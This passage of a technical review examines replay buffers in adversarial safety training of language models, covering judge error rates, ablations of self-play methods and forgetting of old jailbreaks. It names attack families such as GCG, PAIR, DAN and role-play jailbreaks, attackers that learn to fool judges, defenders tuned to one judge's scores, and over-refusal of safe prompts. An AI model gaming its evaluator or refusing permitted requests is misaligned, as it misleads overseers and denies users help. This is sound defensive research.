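The formula shows why this can happen. Suppose d(a, p) is 0.5 and the closest stranger is at a distance of 0.3. The loss is 0.4. If the model gives every face the same output, all distances become zero and the loss falls to 0.2, so a useless model scores better on this triplet. Schroff and colleagues instead chose "semi-hard" strangers, who are farther from the anchor than the matching photograph, but by less than the margin. With a stranger at 0.6, the loss is 0.1, and giving every face the same output would double it.

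A defender can collapse in an equivalent way by refusing every request. Harmless requests in the batch serve the same purpose as the semi-hard triplets because they penalize blanket refusal. Work on language models has also found reasons related to stalled training to prefer prompts of medium difficulty.

Schroff and colleagues also warned that if they searched their entire dataset for the hardest faces, mislabeled and badly photographed ones would dominate. They searched within random batches of around 1,800 images instead, so an extreme case could be selected only when it was in the batch. A failure buffer can likewise draw a random subset of its prompts and replay the hardest ones from it.

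### Separating hard examples from wrong labels

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, measured how much damage wrong labels do. They also proposed an alternative, RHO-loss, which gives each example the score

$$\text{loss of the current model} \;-\; \text{loss of a helper model}$$

The helper is a model, often a small one, trained on separate data. If the helper gets an example right, other data contain enough information to learn it. Suppose the current model has a loss of 2.0 on a correctly labeled photograph of a cat and the helper has a loss of 0.3. The score is the difference, 1.7, so the example is worth training on. A photograph of a cat labeled "truck" might have losses of 4.0 and 3.9. It has the highest loss in the batch, but its score is only 0.1 because the helper's training data don't support the wrong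 label either.

In the comparison below, every method except uniform training selected the top tenth of a larger random batch at each step. The figures are final image-classification accuracies. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard sets of small photographs, and Clothing-1M has naturally unreliable labels from the web.

| Dataset | Uniform | Highest loss | RHO-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 91% |
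| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels randomized | 85% | 28% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels randomized | 50% | 4% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 72% |

On clean CIFAR-10, training on the highest-loss examples worked better than uniform training. Randomizing a tenth of the labels lowered accuracy by 2 points with uniform training and by 62 points with highest-loss training. Much of this difference arises because the method keeps only the tenth of candidates with the highest loss, so mislabeled examples can fill nearly the whole batch once the model has learned the rest. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) had also found, in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, that methods based on high loss degrade on noisy data.

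Mindermann and colleagues tested selecting examples by the size of the update each would cause. Always taking the examples with the largest updates reached only 23% accuracy on the noisy CIFAR-10. Sampling at random, with a higher probability for examples with larger updates, and then applying importance weights reached 84%. This is some of the best evidence for the importance weights that prioritized replay uses as a correction, although here they only brought accuracy back to about the level of uniform training.

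RHO-loss has a serious drawback for safety training. It gives low scores to unusual examples, because the helper has seen few like them and does badly on them. This is often sensible in image classification, since unusual images rarely come up in testing. But attackers look for unusual inputs on purpose, and a helper trained on last month's attacks could make a new attack look unlearnable. The helper would also need frequent retraining. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists the method's extra computation as training the helper, running it over the whole training set, and scoring extra candidates at every step. Developers can reuse the results of the first two across many training runs if the data stay the same, but attackers keep changing the data. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) applies the idea to experience replay, where the data also change during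 training.

### How judge errors fill a failure buffer

A failure buffer gets its labels from a judge, and the judge's mistakes become more common in it as the defender improves. Let u be the share of answers that are unsafe, r the share of unsafe answers the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. Then

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{r\,u}{r\,u+f\,(1-u)}$$

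Suppose a judge flags 90% of unsafe answers (r) and 2% of safe ones (f), and it reviews 10,000 answers. Early in training, when 20% of answers are unsafe, it correctly flags 1,800 and wrongly flags 160, so 92% of its flags are real. Later, when 1% are unsafe, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 198, so only 31% are real. The share of real flags falls even though the judge is no worse, because the defender now gives so many safe answers that wrongly flagging 2% of them produces more false flags than there are failures to catch.

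These rates are somewhat generous by current standards. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled answers, JailbreakQR and JailMeter-Eva. The most accurate judge, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer addresses each one. JailbreakBench's judge asks a language model for a single verdict. The catch rates and JailbreakBench's false-flag rate in the table below are calculated from the other accuracy figures Mu reports.

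| Judge and test set | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers flagged | Real flags when 20% are unsafe | Real flags when 1% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 2% | 92% | 31% |
| JADES, JailbreakQR | 90% | 5.8% | 80% | 14% |
| JADES, JailMeter-Eva | 92% | 3.9% | 85% | 19% |
| JailbreakBench, JailMeter-Eva | 75% | 12% | 62% | 6% |

At the JailbreakQR rates, most of JADES's flags would be false once fewer than 6% of answers were unsafe.

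The last column is probably too pessimistic for a well-trained defender, though. Such a defender gives many plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and JailMeter-Eva leaves refusals out. Some attack success rates in the DACE tests were below 2%, which would be impossible if the judge wrongly flagged 3.9% of safe answers. Still, if 1% of answers are unsafe and the judge catches 90% of them, even a false-flag rate of 1% would make slightly more than half the flags false.

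*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a larger study, supports the pessimistic view. Human labelers read 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged during five kinds of attack on four open models, and they rated 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its remark that higher harm ratings were rarer agrees with the counts.) A judge with r = 90% and f = 4% would produce the same 22% if about 1.2% of all answers were unsafe.

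Attackers can also make a judge's error rate matter more by searching for its errors. One of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten false successes. In one comparison, this attack ranked first, but it fell to last after a correction for false flags. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can also learn to exploit the judge's errors, since it earns the same reward whether it beats the defender or fools the judge.

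Evicting solved cases then raises the share of false failures in the buffer. Suppose training tests 1,000 new answers per round, 1% of them unsafe, and uses the judge from the first example. About 9 real failures and 20 false ones enter the buffer each round. If the defender learns to resist each real attack within a round, those cases are evicted. If the judge repeats its mistakes, the false cases stay, and after ten rounds the buffer holds about 9 real failures and 198 false ones. Only about 30% of batches of eight would then contain a real failure. Training on the false cases would push the defender away from answers that were already safe, perhaps from a careful redirection to a blunt refusal.

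### Judging the flagged cases again

Judging each case again before replaying it can filter out false alarms, but how well this works depends on whether the judge's errors are independent. When 1% of answers are unsafe, requiring two flags raises the share of replayed cases that are real failures from 31% to 95%, provided the errors are independent and each case keeps producing the same kind of answer. The share stays at 31% if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

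Switching to a different judge may not be enough. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four other judges on a subset of the flagged answers, half of them harmful and half harmless, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. Averaging their scores didn't fix this, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The test is harsh because one judge had already misclassified every harmless answer in it, but a failure buffer contains the same kind of case.

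The evidence from search engines is more encouraging. Developers train them on hard negatives, which are passages that resemble a good answer to a query but supposedly don't answer it. Many of them do answer it, and *ARHN* (2026) still describes such errors as a persistent problem. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a cheap language model to look for wrongly labeled passages and a stronger one to check the results. They found at least one such passage for more than half of the queries in MS MARCO, a widely used training set.

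Thakur and colleagues then compared relabeling the passages as correct answers with deleting them. Relabeling raised the average score of one search model from 0.508 to 0.515 and that of a larger one from 0.504 to 0.518, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting raised the first model's score only to 0.511 and lowered the larger model's to 0.502. The gains are small, but they came from using a checker that agreed only moderately with human assessors.

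For a failure buffer, relabeling would mean turning a wrongly flagged answer into an example of good behavior instead of discarding it. Developers could also have people check only the cases that have remained in the buffer through the most replays. Each of these is likely to be either a weakness that training has failed to fix or a mistake by the judge. A buffer of 80 prompts is small enough for a person to read in full.

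## Does replaying past failures make a language model safer?

To find out whether replay makes a language model safer, researchers have to train the same system with and without its buffer and compare the results. The comparison matters because two earlier adversarial training methods greatly reduced attack success without a failure buffer.

### Gains without a failure buffer

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker and a defender in alternation, both starting from a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters. In each round, the attacker received prompts that had worked in the previous round and wrote similar ones. Two reward models then scored the defender's answers for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker, while the defender trained only on its own answers that scored well on both measures. The defender therefore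 usually learned nothing directly from the prompts that drew unsafe answers. Only the two models' weights and the latest successful attacks carried over between rounds. Even so, the rate of unsafe answers fell by up to 84.7% over four rounds.

*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the defender on its failures only in the round that produced them. In each of three rounds, the attacker wrote five prompts from each of 5,000 seeds, and the defender answered every prompt five times. Training then used pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, making the safe answer more likely and the unsafe one less likely. The next round began with the updated models and new prompts. On the project's own test set, the attack success rate fell from 62.2% to 21.4%, then to 11.0% and 7.0%.

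Old attacks did not become effective again overall. Diao and colleagues kept each round's attacker for testing, and the original one succeeded on 54.9% of attempts against the original defender, then on 16.4%, 6.3% and 3.1% against its successors. The later defenders never trained against that attacker again. A falling average can hide individual attacks that have started working again, but over three rounds there was no general relapse for a replay buffer to prevent.

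Another test by Diao and colleagues is weaker evidence against buffers than it appears. They pooled the training data from all three rounds and used it to update the original defender once. Its ASR was 26.8%, worse than the 21.4% it reached after the first round alone. Much of the pooled data came from later, stronger defenders, and the original model may have gained little from correcting mistakes it did not make. But the single update also removed the model's step-by-step improvement, which Diao and colleagues consider the main advantage of working in rounds. A better test of replay would have kept the three rounds and added old failures to the second and third. Neither project ran that test, so their results provide a baseline for buffers but don't show whether a buffer would beat it.

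### How Safety Self-Play chooses what to replay

Wang and colleagues ran the comparison. Safety Self-Play stores an attack prompt in the defender's buffer when the defender's reward is below 0.5, and a harmful goal in the attacker's buffer when the attacker's reward is below 0.5. The two rewards always add up to 1, so almost every conversation is a failure for one side. Nothing is stored only when the judge score is 3, which gives each side exactly 0.5.

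Each training step combines new conversations with cases replayed from both buffers. The method picks those cases with this priority:

$$\text{priority}_i=(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

Here r̄ is the case's latest reward and n is the number of times the method has replayed it. The first term favors bad failures, and the second, weighted by c, favors cases with few replays. The second term comes from a standard method for choosing among options whose value is uncertain.

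With N = 100 and c = 0.5, a case with a reward of 0, the worst possible, and nine replays scores 1 + 0.5 × √(4.61/10), or about 1.34. A case with a reward of 0.3 and no replays scores 0.7 + 0.5 × √4.61, or about 1.77, so the milder failure is replayed first. If its reward stays at 0.3, it remains ahead after one replay, at 1.46, and falls behind after the second, at 1.32.

In the experiments c was √2, about 1.41, which gives the replay count much more influence than the reward. The judge's five-point scale leaves only two possible rewards in the defender's buffer, 0 and 0.25, so the reward term differs by at most 0.25 between any two cases. In a buffer of 80 cases, the first replay lowers a case's priority by 0.87, the second by 0.38 and the third by 0.23. For the first couple of replays, the rule therefore picks whichever case has been replayed least, and the reward only breaks ties. With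 these settings, the rule behaves more like the staleness term in Prioritized Level Replay, which spreads replays across the buffer, than like a way to focus on hard cases, which is how Wang and colleagues present it.

Wang and colleagues define N as the number of cases in the buffer in their main text, but as the total number of replays in their pseudocode. The buffer's size levels off near 80, while the total number of replays keeps growing. After 3,000 replays, the second definition would make the replay-count term about 35% larger than the first. It would also let a case that hasn't been replayed recently slowly regain priority as others are replayed, as in the standard method. With c at √2, the replay count dominates under either definition, so the ambiguity probably had little effect on the results, but anyone rebuilding the system has to guess which definition was used.

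### What happened without replay

The ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, tested six attacks on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens to append to a request, and SAA is another optimization-based attack. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly, while DAN and DeepInception use role-play scenarios. Wang and colleagues trained one version with no replay and another that sampled cases uniformly from the buffers. The averages below are calculated from their results for each attack.

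| Model | GCG, no replay | GCG, uniform | GCG, priority | Average, no replay | Average, uniform | Average, priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 4.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 9.8% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Mistral3-8B | 9.5% | 8.3% | 8.5% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Replay helped in all 24 combinations of model and attack, even with uniform draws, but uniform replay lowered the average ASR by only 0.6 to 1.0 points. The priority rule lowered it by about 2 more points on three of the models, but by only 0.3 more on Mistral, where it did slightly worse than uniform draws under GCG, PAIR and TAP.

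Most of the safety improvement came from self-play itself. Without any defense, the six attacks succeeded against Qwen 78% of the time on average, and self-play without replay reduced that to 5.1%. MART, which Wang and colleagues ran as a baseline, averaged 12.9%. Adding replay to self-play removed about three-fifths of the remaining successes on Qwen and about a fifth on Mistral. If the reduction on Qwen is real, it would be a large improvement for a model that already resists most attacks.

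Wang and colleagues averaged three runs of each experiment but did not publish the spread between them, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of a few tenths of a point means anything. Their attack success rate for the full method on Vicuna under SAA is also inconsistent, at 5.1% in the main results and 10.1% in the ablation. The version without replay scored 12.5%, so replay lowered the rate by either 7.4 or 2.4 points in that test. The other five Vicuna figures match.

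The amount of training is a bigger concern. Each step with replay trains on both new and replayed conversations, so removing replay also reduces the number of conversations per step. The description of the ablation includes no adjustment for this, so some of the benefit could come from training on more conversations. Replacing the replayed conversations with newly generated attacks would have separated this effect from that of replay itself.

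The ablation also removes both buffers at once. Replaying goals the attacker had failed on could make it stronger and so give the defender better practice, so the defender might improve even if its own buffer did nothing. Training the attacker could also change the defender directly, because both roles share one set of weights. That sharing does seem to matter. When Wang and colleagues gave each role its own model and kept replay, ASR rose by more than it did when they removed replay, again in all 24 combinations. They would have needed two more versions, each with only one of the buffers, to isolate the effect of the defender's buffer.

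It is also unclear whether the safer model stayed as helpful. Safety Self-Play trains only on harmful goals and has no reward for answering harmless requests. After training with the full method, Qwen refused 25.3% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. It refused more with each of the four other defenses in the comparison, but there is no figure for the original model or for the version without replay. Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 79.5 to 72.6, and its score on the HumanEval coding test fell from 84.8 to 78.0. Replay might have contributed to either drop or kept it from being larger.

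Wang and colleagues also plotted the rewards during training. Without replay, the attacker's and defender's rewards mirrored each other around 0.5 with no lasting trend. With replay, both rose gradually, which they interpret as both roles reaching a higher level. But the two rewards add up to 1 in any one conversation, so both averages can rise only if they cover different conversations, such as replayed goals for the attacker and replayed prompts for the defender. The model was probably improving on the contents of its buffers, which is weaker evidence of safety than a lower ASR under outside attacks.

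The average reward of 0.5 in the flat curves corresponds to an average judge score of 3, which the evaluation counts as a successful attack. So the model's own attacker was still doing well against it in training, while the six outside attacks succeeded only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested that kind of attacker on six other models, where it was among the strongest, but did not report how often it beat the finished defender. That success rate would be more useful for judging the remaining weaknesses than a more precise GCG result.

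### Replaying attacks to the defender alone

DACE tests the defender's buffer more cleanly because it replays attacks only to the defender. The attacker uses the same archive only to see which strategies are scarce. Yu and colleagues built DACE on MAGIC, an earlier method that trains an attacker and a defender against each other. They switched three additions on and off: replay, the labels that sort attacks into 120 strategies, and the attacker's bonus for scarce strategies. Pairing their results shows the effect of replay with three kinds of attacker. The figures are ASRs for Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 adversarial prompts from the WildJailBreak collection.

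| Attacker | Without replay | With replay | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC's attacker | 19.8% | 17.8% | 2.0 points |
| With strategy labels | 19.3% | 15.0% | 4.3 points |
| With labels and the scarcity bonus | 16.0% | 6.8% | 9.2 points |

Replay helped more as the attacks became more varied. This makes sense because a buffer can only store the failures the attacker finds. This limit may also help explain why the benefit of replay appears modest in Safety Self-Play, which does not reward varied attacks.

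Each figure in the table comes from a single training run. Yu and colleagues repeated two of the six versions three times, and the standard deviation was 1.6 points for plain MAGIC and 0.7 for full DACE. The 2-point reduction could easily be noise, but the 9-point reduction is far too large to be noise.

Replay made the defender refuse fewer safe requests here. With the full attacker, adding replay raised the share it answered on XSTest, another test of over-refusal, from 90% to 94%. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of ordinary answers, rose from 30.5% to 36.0%. One likely reason is that DACE's attacker also disguises harmless requests as suspicious ones and succeeds if the defender refuses them. The archive can therefore store over-refusals as well as unsafe answers, and replay corrects both. Safety Self-Play has no equivalent, but one would be easy to add.

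The ablation still does not clearly separate the effect of replay from the effect of extra training. The defender trains on 64 new attacks and 32 replayed ones at each step, so replay gives it 50% more prompts to answer. Yu and colleagues describe the ablation's budgets as matched, but they do not say whether the versions without replay received 32 more new attacks instead.

The size of the effect is also in doubt because it depends on the judge. Qwen3Guard scored these tests and had also supplied the reward during training, so the defender had been learning to score well with that judge. When Yu and colleagues rescored the finished models on the same prompts with two other judges, WildGuard and GPT-4o, the ASR of full DACE rose from 6.8% to 25.7% with both. The ASR of plain MAGIC rose from 19.8% to 46.7% with WildGuard and to 26.2% with GPT-4o. DACE's lead over MAGIC was therefore 13 percentage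 points with Qwen3Guard, 21 with WildGuard and half a point with GPT-4o.

As Yu and colleagues point out, DACE still did better than MAGIC in nearly all their other comparisons with the new judges, which supports the method as a whole. But they did not rescore the version without replay, so nobody knows how much of the 9.2-point reduction would remain under those judges. The Safety Self-Play results are open to the same doubt, because its evaluation uses the same scoring scheme as its training reward.

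### A pool of attacks on classifiers

Classifiers can be scored without a judge, because their answers are either right or wrong. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) mostly studied language models turned into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. An attack added a short string of tokens to a text that the model had classified correctly, and succeeded if the model's answer changed.

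Adversarial training used a growing pool. Each round attacked 200 texts, added them all to the pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples, up to 800 of which came from the pool. The rest were ordinary texts. The pool is not strictly a failure buffer, since it also accepts attacks that did not work, and it never evicts anything. When the pool held more than 800 attacks, the method ranked them by the model's loss and by how recent they were, averaged the two ranks and gave each attack the weight

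$$w_i=\exp\!\left(0.005\cdot\frac{r_i^{\text{loss}}+r_i^{\text{time}}}{2}\right)$$

with higher ranks for larger losses and newer attacks. A drop of about 140 places in the average rank halves the weight.

This rule favors new attacks over old ones, even when the old ones cause larger losses. If the pool holds 2,000 attacks after ten rounds, the oldest has a recency rank of 1, so its average rank is only about 1,000 even if it causes the largest loss. A brand-new attack with a middling loss has an average rank of 1,500 and gets about 12 times the weight. An old attack that starts working again could therefore go a long time without being replayed while the pool fills with newer, less serious cases.

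Reusing attacks from a pool saves a great deal of computation in this setting. Howe and colleagues mainly used GCG, which runs the model on 128 candidate strings at every step. They gave it 8 steps per attack at the start of training and 64 at the end, because weak attacks rarely succeeded against the later models. Based on those settings, finding one attack takes roughly 350 to 2,800 times as much computation as training on it once. From the fifth round on, at least 600 of the 800 attacked examples in each round are replays, which take almost no computation to retrieve.

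On several tasks, adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further training brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. But these results do not test the sampling rule, because Howe and colleagues did not compare it with another rule or with training only on new attacks. For the first four rounds, the pool holds no more than 800 attacks and the model trains on all of them, so most of the early improvement happened before the rule could have any effect. Howe and colleagues also trained larger models for fewer rounds, to keep the amount of computation similar. The largest had only five rounds, so the rule affected only the last one, when it left out 200 of 1,000 attacks. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and would provide a much better test of the rule.

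Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs to reach an attack success rate of 2% as the defender puts more compute into adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the relationship was close to a straight line with a slope below 1 for every model size. This means that when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker needed less than double to reach the same success rate, so the attacker would gain if both sides doubled. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much compute to double the amount the attacker needs.

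Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become robust, although each round took more compute. For the same amount of compute spent on defense, larger models also took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. The trend was less favorable to the defender when attacks differed from those used in training, and no model trained against adversarial strings at the end of a text reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

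A pool reduces the compute a defender needs, since training does not have to search for the attacks it replays. The slopes that Howe and colleagues found already include that saving. Replay that used less compute would therefore not be enough to change the balance between attacker and defender at the model sizes they tested, unless choosing better attacks to replay made each round of training more effective.

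## Does a buffer stop the model forgetting old attacks?

The ablations in Safety Self-Play and DACE compared how often attacks succeeded at the end of training. An attack that succeeds at that point may be one the defender never learned to resist, or one it learned to resist and later forgot. To tell these apart, researchers have to run the same attacks or attackers at several points in training. Few have done this with language models, so much of the case for keeping old failures comes from game theory and work on image classifiers.

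### Why training against the newest opponent can go in circles

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of the problem. Suppose an attacker and a defender take turns training, each only to beat the other's latest version.

| Round | Attacker plays | Defender answers | The same defender against the round 1 attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | Wins |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | Draws |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | Loses |
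| 4 | Rock | Paper | Wins |

Neither the attacker nor the defender gets any stronger, however long training continues. In every round, the defender beats the attacker it trained against, which makes training appear to work. But in round 3 it loses to the attacker it beat in round 1, and in round 4 the sequence starts again.

George Brown proposed a remedy in 1951 under the name fictitious play. Each player picks the move that would have done best on average against everything the opponent has played so far. For the defender this is

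$$d_{t+1}\in\arg\max_{d}\;\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}u(d,a_k)$$

where a is the attacker's move in each past round and u is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that when one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average behavior approaches an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each move a third of the time, which no opponent can beat on average. The moves themselves keep rotating, in longer and longer runs, so a player's latest move is as easy to beat as ever. This is a problem for safety training because a developer releases one defender, usually a late one, and not the average of them all.

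No single move in rock-paper-scissors beats both rock and paper, but a language model reads the prompt before it answers, so one model can in principle resist both role-play attacks and encoded ones. It forgets because the same weights handle both, and an update that fixes one weakness can undo the fix for another. Training one defender against a mixture of old and new attacks could therefore work better than the game suggests.

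The mixture can be uneven. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, trained partly against saved copies of earlier agents and more often played the ones it still lost to. One of its rules weights each copy by a power of 1 − w, where w is the current agent's chance of beating it. With a power of 2 and three copies that the agent beats 95%, 50% and 20% of the time, the shares are about 0.3%, 28% and 72%. This saves a lot of computation on opponents the agent has mastered, but if the agent starts losing to the first copy again, it will play few matches that could reveal the change. AlphaStar's developers also reserved some matches for old versions that the agent could no longer beat.

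### Training on everything gathered so far

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, applies a similar idea to stored data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) designed it for models that learn by copying an expert, and tested it on a car-racing game, among other tasks, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A model trained on a good driver's recordings has seen little of the edge of the track, because the driver rarely went there. A small mistake takes the model somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes larger ones.

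DAgger lets the model drive, records the situations it gets into, asks the expert what to do in each and adds the answers to the data. In early rounds the expert can share the driving. The next model then trains on the whole collection. In roughly the notation of *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), the new model is

$$\hat\pi_{i+1}=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{s\in D_1\cup\dots\cup D_i}\ell\big(\pi(s),\pi^*(s)\big)$$

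where D₁ to Dᵢ are the situations from each round, π* is the expert and ℓ measures how far the model's action is from the expert's. A failure buffer that never evicted anything would work in much the same way, with an attacker leading the defender into unfamiliar situations and a person or another model supplying safe answers.

DAgger comes with a guarantee about regret, which compares the models produced along the way with the best single model in hindsight:

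$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i(\hat\pi_i)\;-\;\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i(\pi)\;\le\;\gamma_N$$

L is a model's average loss on the data from one round. A training method has no regret if the limit γ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds N grows. The best of the N models does at least as well as their average. So if a single model would have done well on all the data, DAgger produces a model that does nearly as well in the situations its own actions lead to.

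This requires the expert's average share of the driving to shrink to zero. As with the 2010 object detector's cache, the proof for training on pooled data also needs a convex loss (here with a minimum degree of curvature) and an exact minimum in every round. A neural network meets neither condition. The expert must also be able to label any situation, which is easier for a clear jailbreak than for a borderline request.

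Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to averages. If the best single defender fails on 2% of the collected cases and γ is 1%, the models' average failure rate can be as high as 3%. A defender could reach that figure by failing on every example of one kind of encoded attack that makes up 3% of the cases, and on no others.

DAgger's guarantee doesn't depend on keeping old data. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that it holds for any no-regret method, including some that learn from each new batch as it arrives, such as gradient descent. DAgger is therefore a good argument that training on the full history can work, but it doesn't prove that training without the history fails. It also doesn't support Safety Self-Play's practice of evicting a case after a single safe answer, because DAgger keeps all its data.

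### How much image models forget

Researchers can measure forgetting more easily in image classifiers, where an attack is a change to the pixels that is usually too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training computes new changes for every image on each pass through the data, using the model's current weights. Wang and Ding (2025), in *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*, divided training into five equal stages. In each stage they saved the altered images that the model classified correctly, and at the end they tested the finished model on all five sets. These are its accuracies when the attack limits how much each pixel can change:

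| Dataset | Images from stage 1 | Images from stage 5 | Average of all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| SVHN | 88.6% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.7% | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 59.0% | 75.8% | 75.6% |

Wang and Ding count the whole drop from 100% as forgetting, but some of it comes from how they built the sets. They saved only images that the model classified correctly, some of them probably by a narrow margin. Any later change in the weights will make the model misclassify a few of these, and the sets contain no images that started out wrong and could offset the loss. This would explain why accuracy also fell about 10 points on the CIFAR-10 images from stage 5, which the model had little time to forget. Accuracy fell only 2 points more on the oldest CIFAR-10 images than on the newest. The difference was 12 points on CIFAR-100 and 17 on TinyImageNet,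 which is much better evidence that the model forgets old attacks.

Even prompts that a defender had recently learned to refuse would sometimes work again by chance if a developer retested them. The relapse rate for old prompts therefore means little without a rate for recent ones to compare it with.

In a harsher experiment, Wang and Ding collected the altered images from the end of each stage, then trained a new model on one set at a time, without the earlier sets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the first set fell from 93.3% to 42.2%. Ordinary adversarial training changes its attacks more gradually, so this is closer to a worst case.

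They also tried adding replay buffers that could hold 500,000 altered images, ten times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The table compares some of these buffers with methods that use earlier versions of the model instead. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks.

| Added to standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
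| Nothing | 85.3% | 47.7% |
| Replay of stored images | 82.7% | 47.8% |
| Replay of stored images with the model's old outputs | 82.8% | 48.0% |
| Replay of images selected by their effect on training | 82.2% | 47.1% |
| Penalty for departing from the previous version's outputs | 83.8% | 50.5% |
| Wang and Ding's method | 84.5% | 51.6% |

Replay barely changed robustness and reduced accuracy on normal images by 2 to 3 points. With TRADES, a second form of adversarial training, replay's effect on robustness ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of one point, and the drop in accuracy on normal images was similar.

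Wang and Ding's own method saves a copy of the model every 20 passes through the data instead of keeping old images. On each newly altered image, it penalizes differences between the current model's predictions and the copies', giving more weight to copies that assign a high probability to the correct answer. This reduced the average loss on the saved sets from 10.0 to 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and from 24.4 to 16.3 points on TinyImageNet.

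The researchers did not publish a measurement of forgetting for the replay buffers, so the poor results may mean that the buffers failed to prevent forgetting, or that they prevented it without making the model more robust. The second explanation is plausible because an image altered to fool an early model is often only a weak attack on a later one.

Neither explanation carries over easily to language models. In these experiments, each image attack took only ten small steps to compute, and every training pass generated new attacks on the same images. New attacks therefore overlapped heavily with old ones. An attacker looking for jailbreaks finds far fewer failures and can stop producing a whole family of attacks. Stored prompts may then be the only examples of that family left in the defender's training. The image buffers also held a random sample of everything the model had seen, whereas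 a failure buffer mostly holds cases where the model did badly.

### Adding rules instead of changing weights

Another way to avoid forgetting is to keep part of the defense outside the model. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RvB*, protected a chat model with a guardrail, a filter that checks each prompt against a set of written rules. In each of four rounds, an attacker searched for prompts that got past the filter. A language model then read the successful ones and wrote more general rules, which were added to the existing set. The system also tested the new rules on harmless prompts to make sure they didn't block too much. No model's weights changed. A second experiment used the same loop to repair security flaws in a web application by changing its source code.

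Huang and colleagues tested the guardrail from each round on successful attacks from earlier rounds. Later guardrails blocked more of the old attacks, including those from round 1, so they conclude that the system avoids catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old abilities while learning new ones. This result is less surprising than it would be for a trained model, because adding a rule leaves the older rules in place. The filter could still have applied the early rules less reliably as the rule set grew, but that apparently did not happen in four rounds.

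The improvement on old attacks suggests that rules written for later attacks also caught earlier ones that had slipped through, but some of it could be luck. An attack entered the test only if it had got past the guardrail in use at the time. The guardrail is a language model, and if its decisions vary, it will block some of those attacks on a second try even with the same rules. The image experiments had the opposite selection effect, since the saved cases could only get worse.

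New attacks remained a much bigger problem than old ones. The guardrail resisted the current attacker on 45% of harmful goals in the last round, up from 0% at the start, so the attacker still succeeded on more than half. Successful attacks did take more attempts, averaging 11.1 compared with 1.5 at the start.

A developer could combine rules with a failure buffer by writing a rule for each case that is removed from the buffer during training. The rule would still block that attack even if the model later lost the ability to resist it.

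### Going back to the original model

Lifelong Safety Alignment (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025, *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*) does change the weights, but it never trains a new defender from an earlier defender's weights. The attacker is a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. It starts with strategies that GPT-4o extracted from ten papers on jailbreaks, and uses them to pursue about 4,000 harmful goals. Attacks that work go into a "successful" buffer, which is a failure buffer from the defender's point of view. Attacks that don't work go into a "failed" buffer for the attacker to revise.

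The attacker stops once it has succeeded on 95% of the goals or gone through the loop five times. A separate model then writes refusals to the stored attacks. To limit forgetting, training restarts from the original defender and uses all the accumulated attacks and refusals together, along with ordinary conversations to keep the defender helpful.

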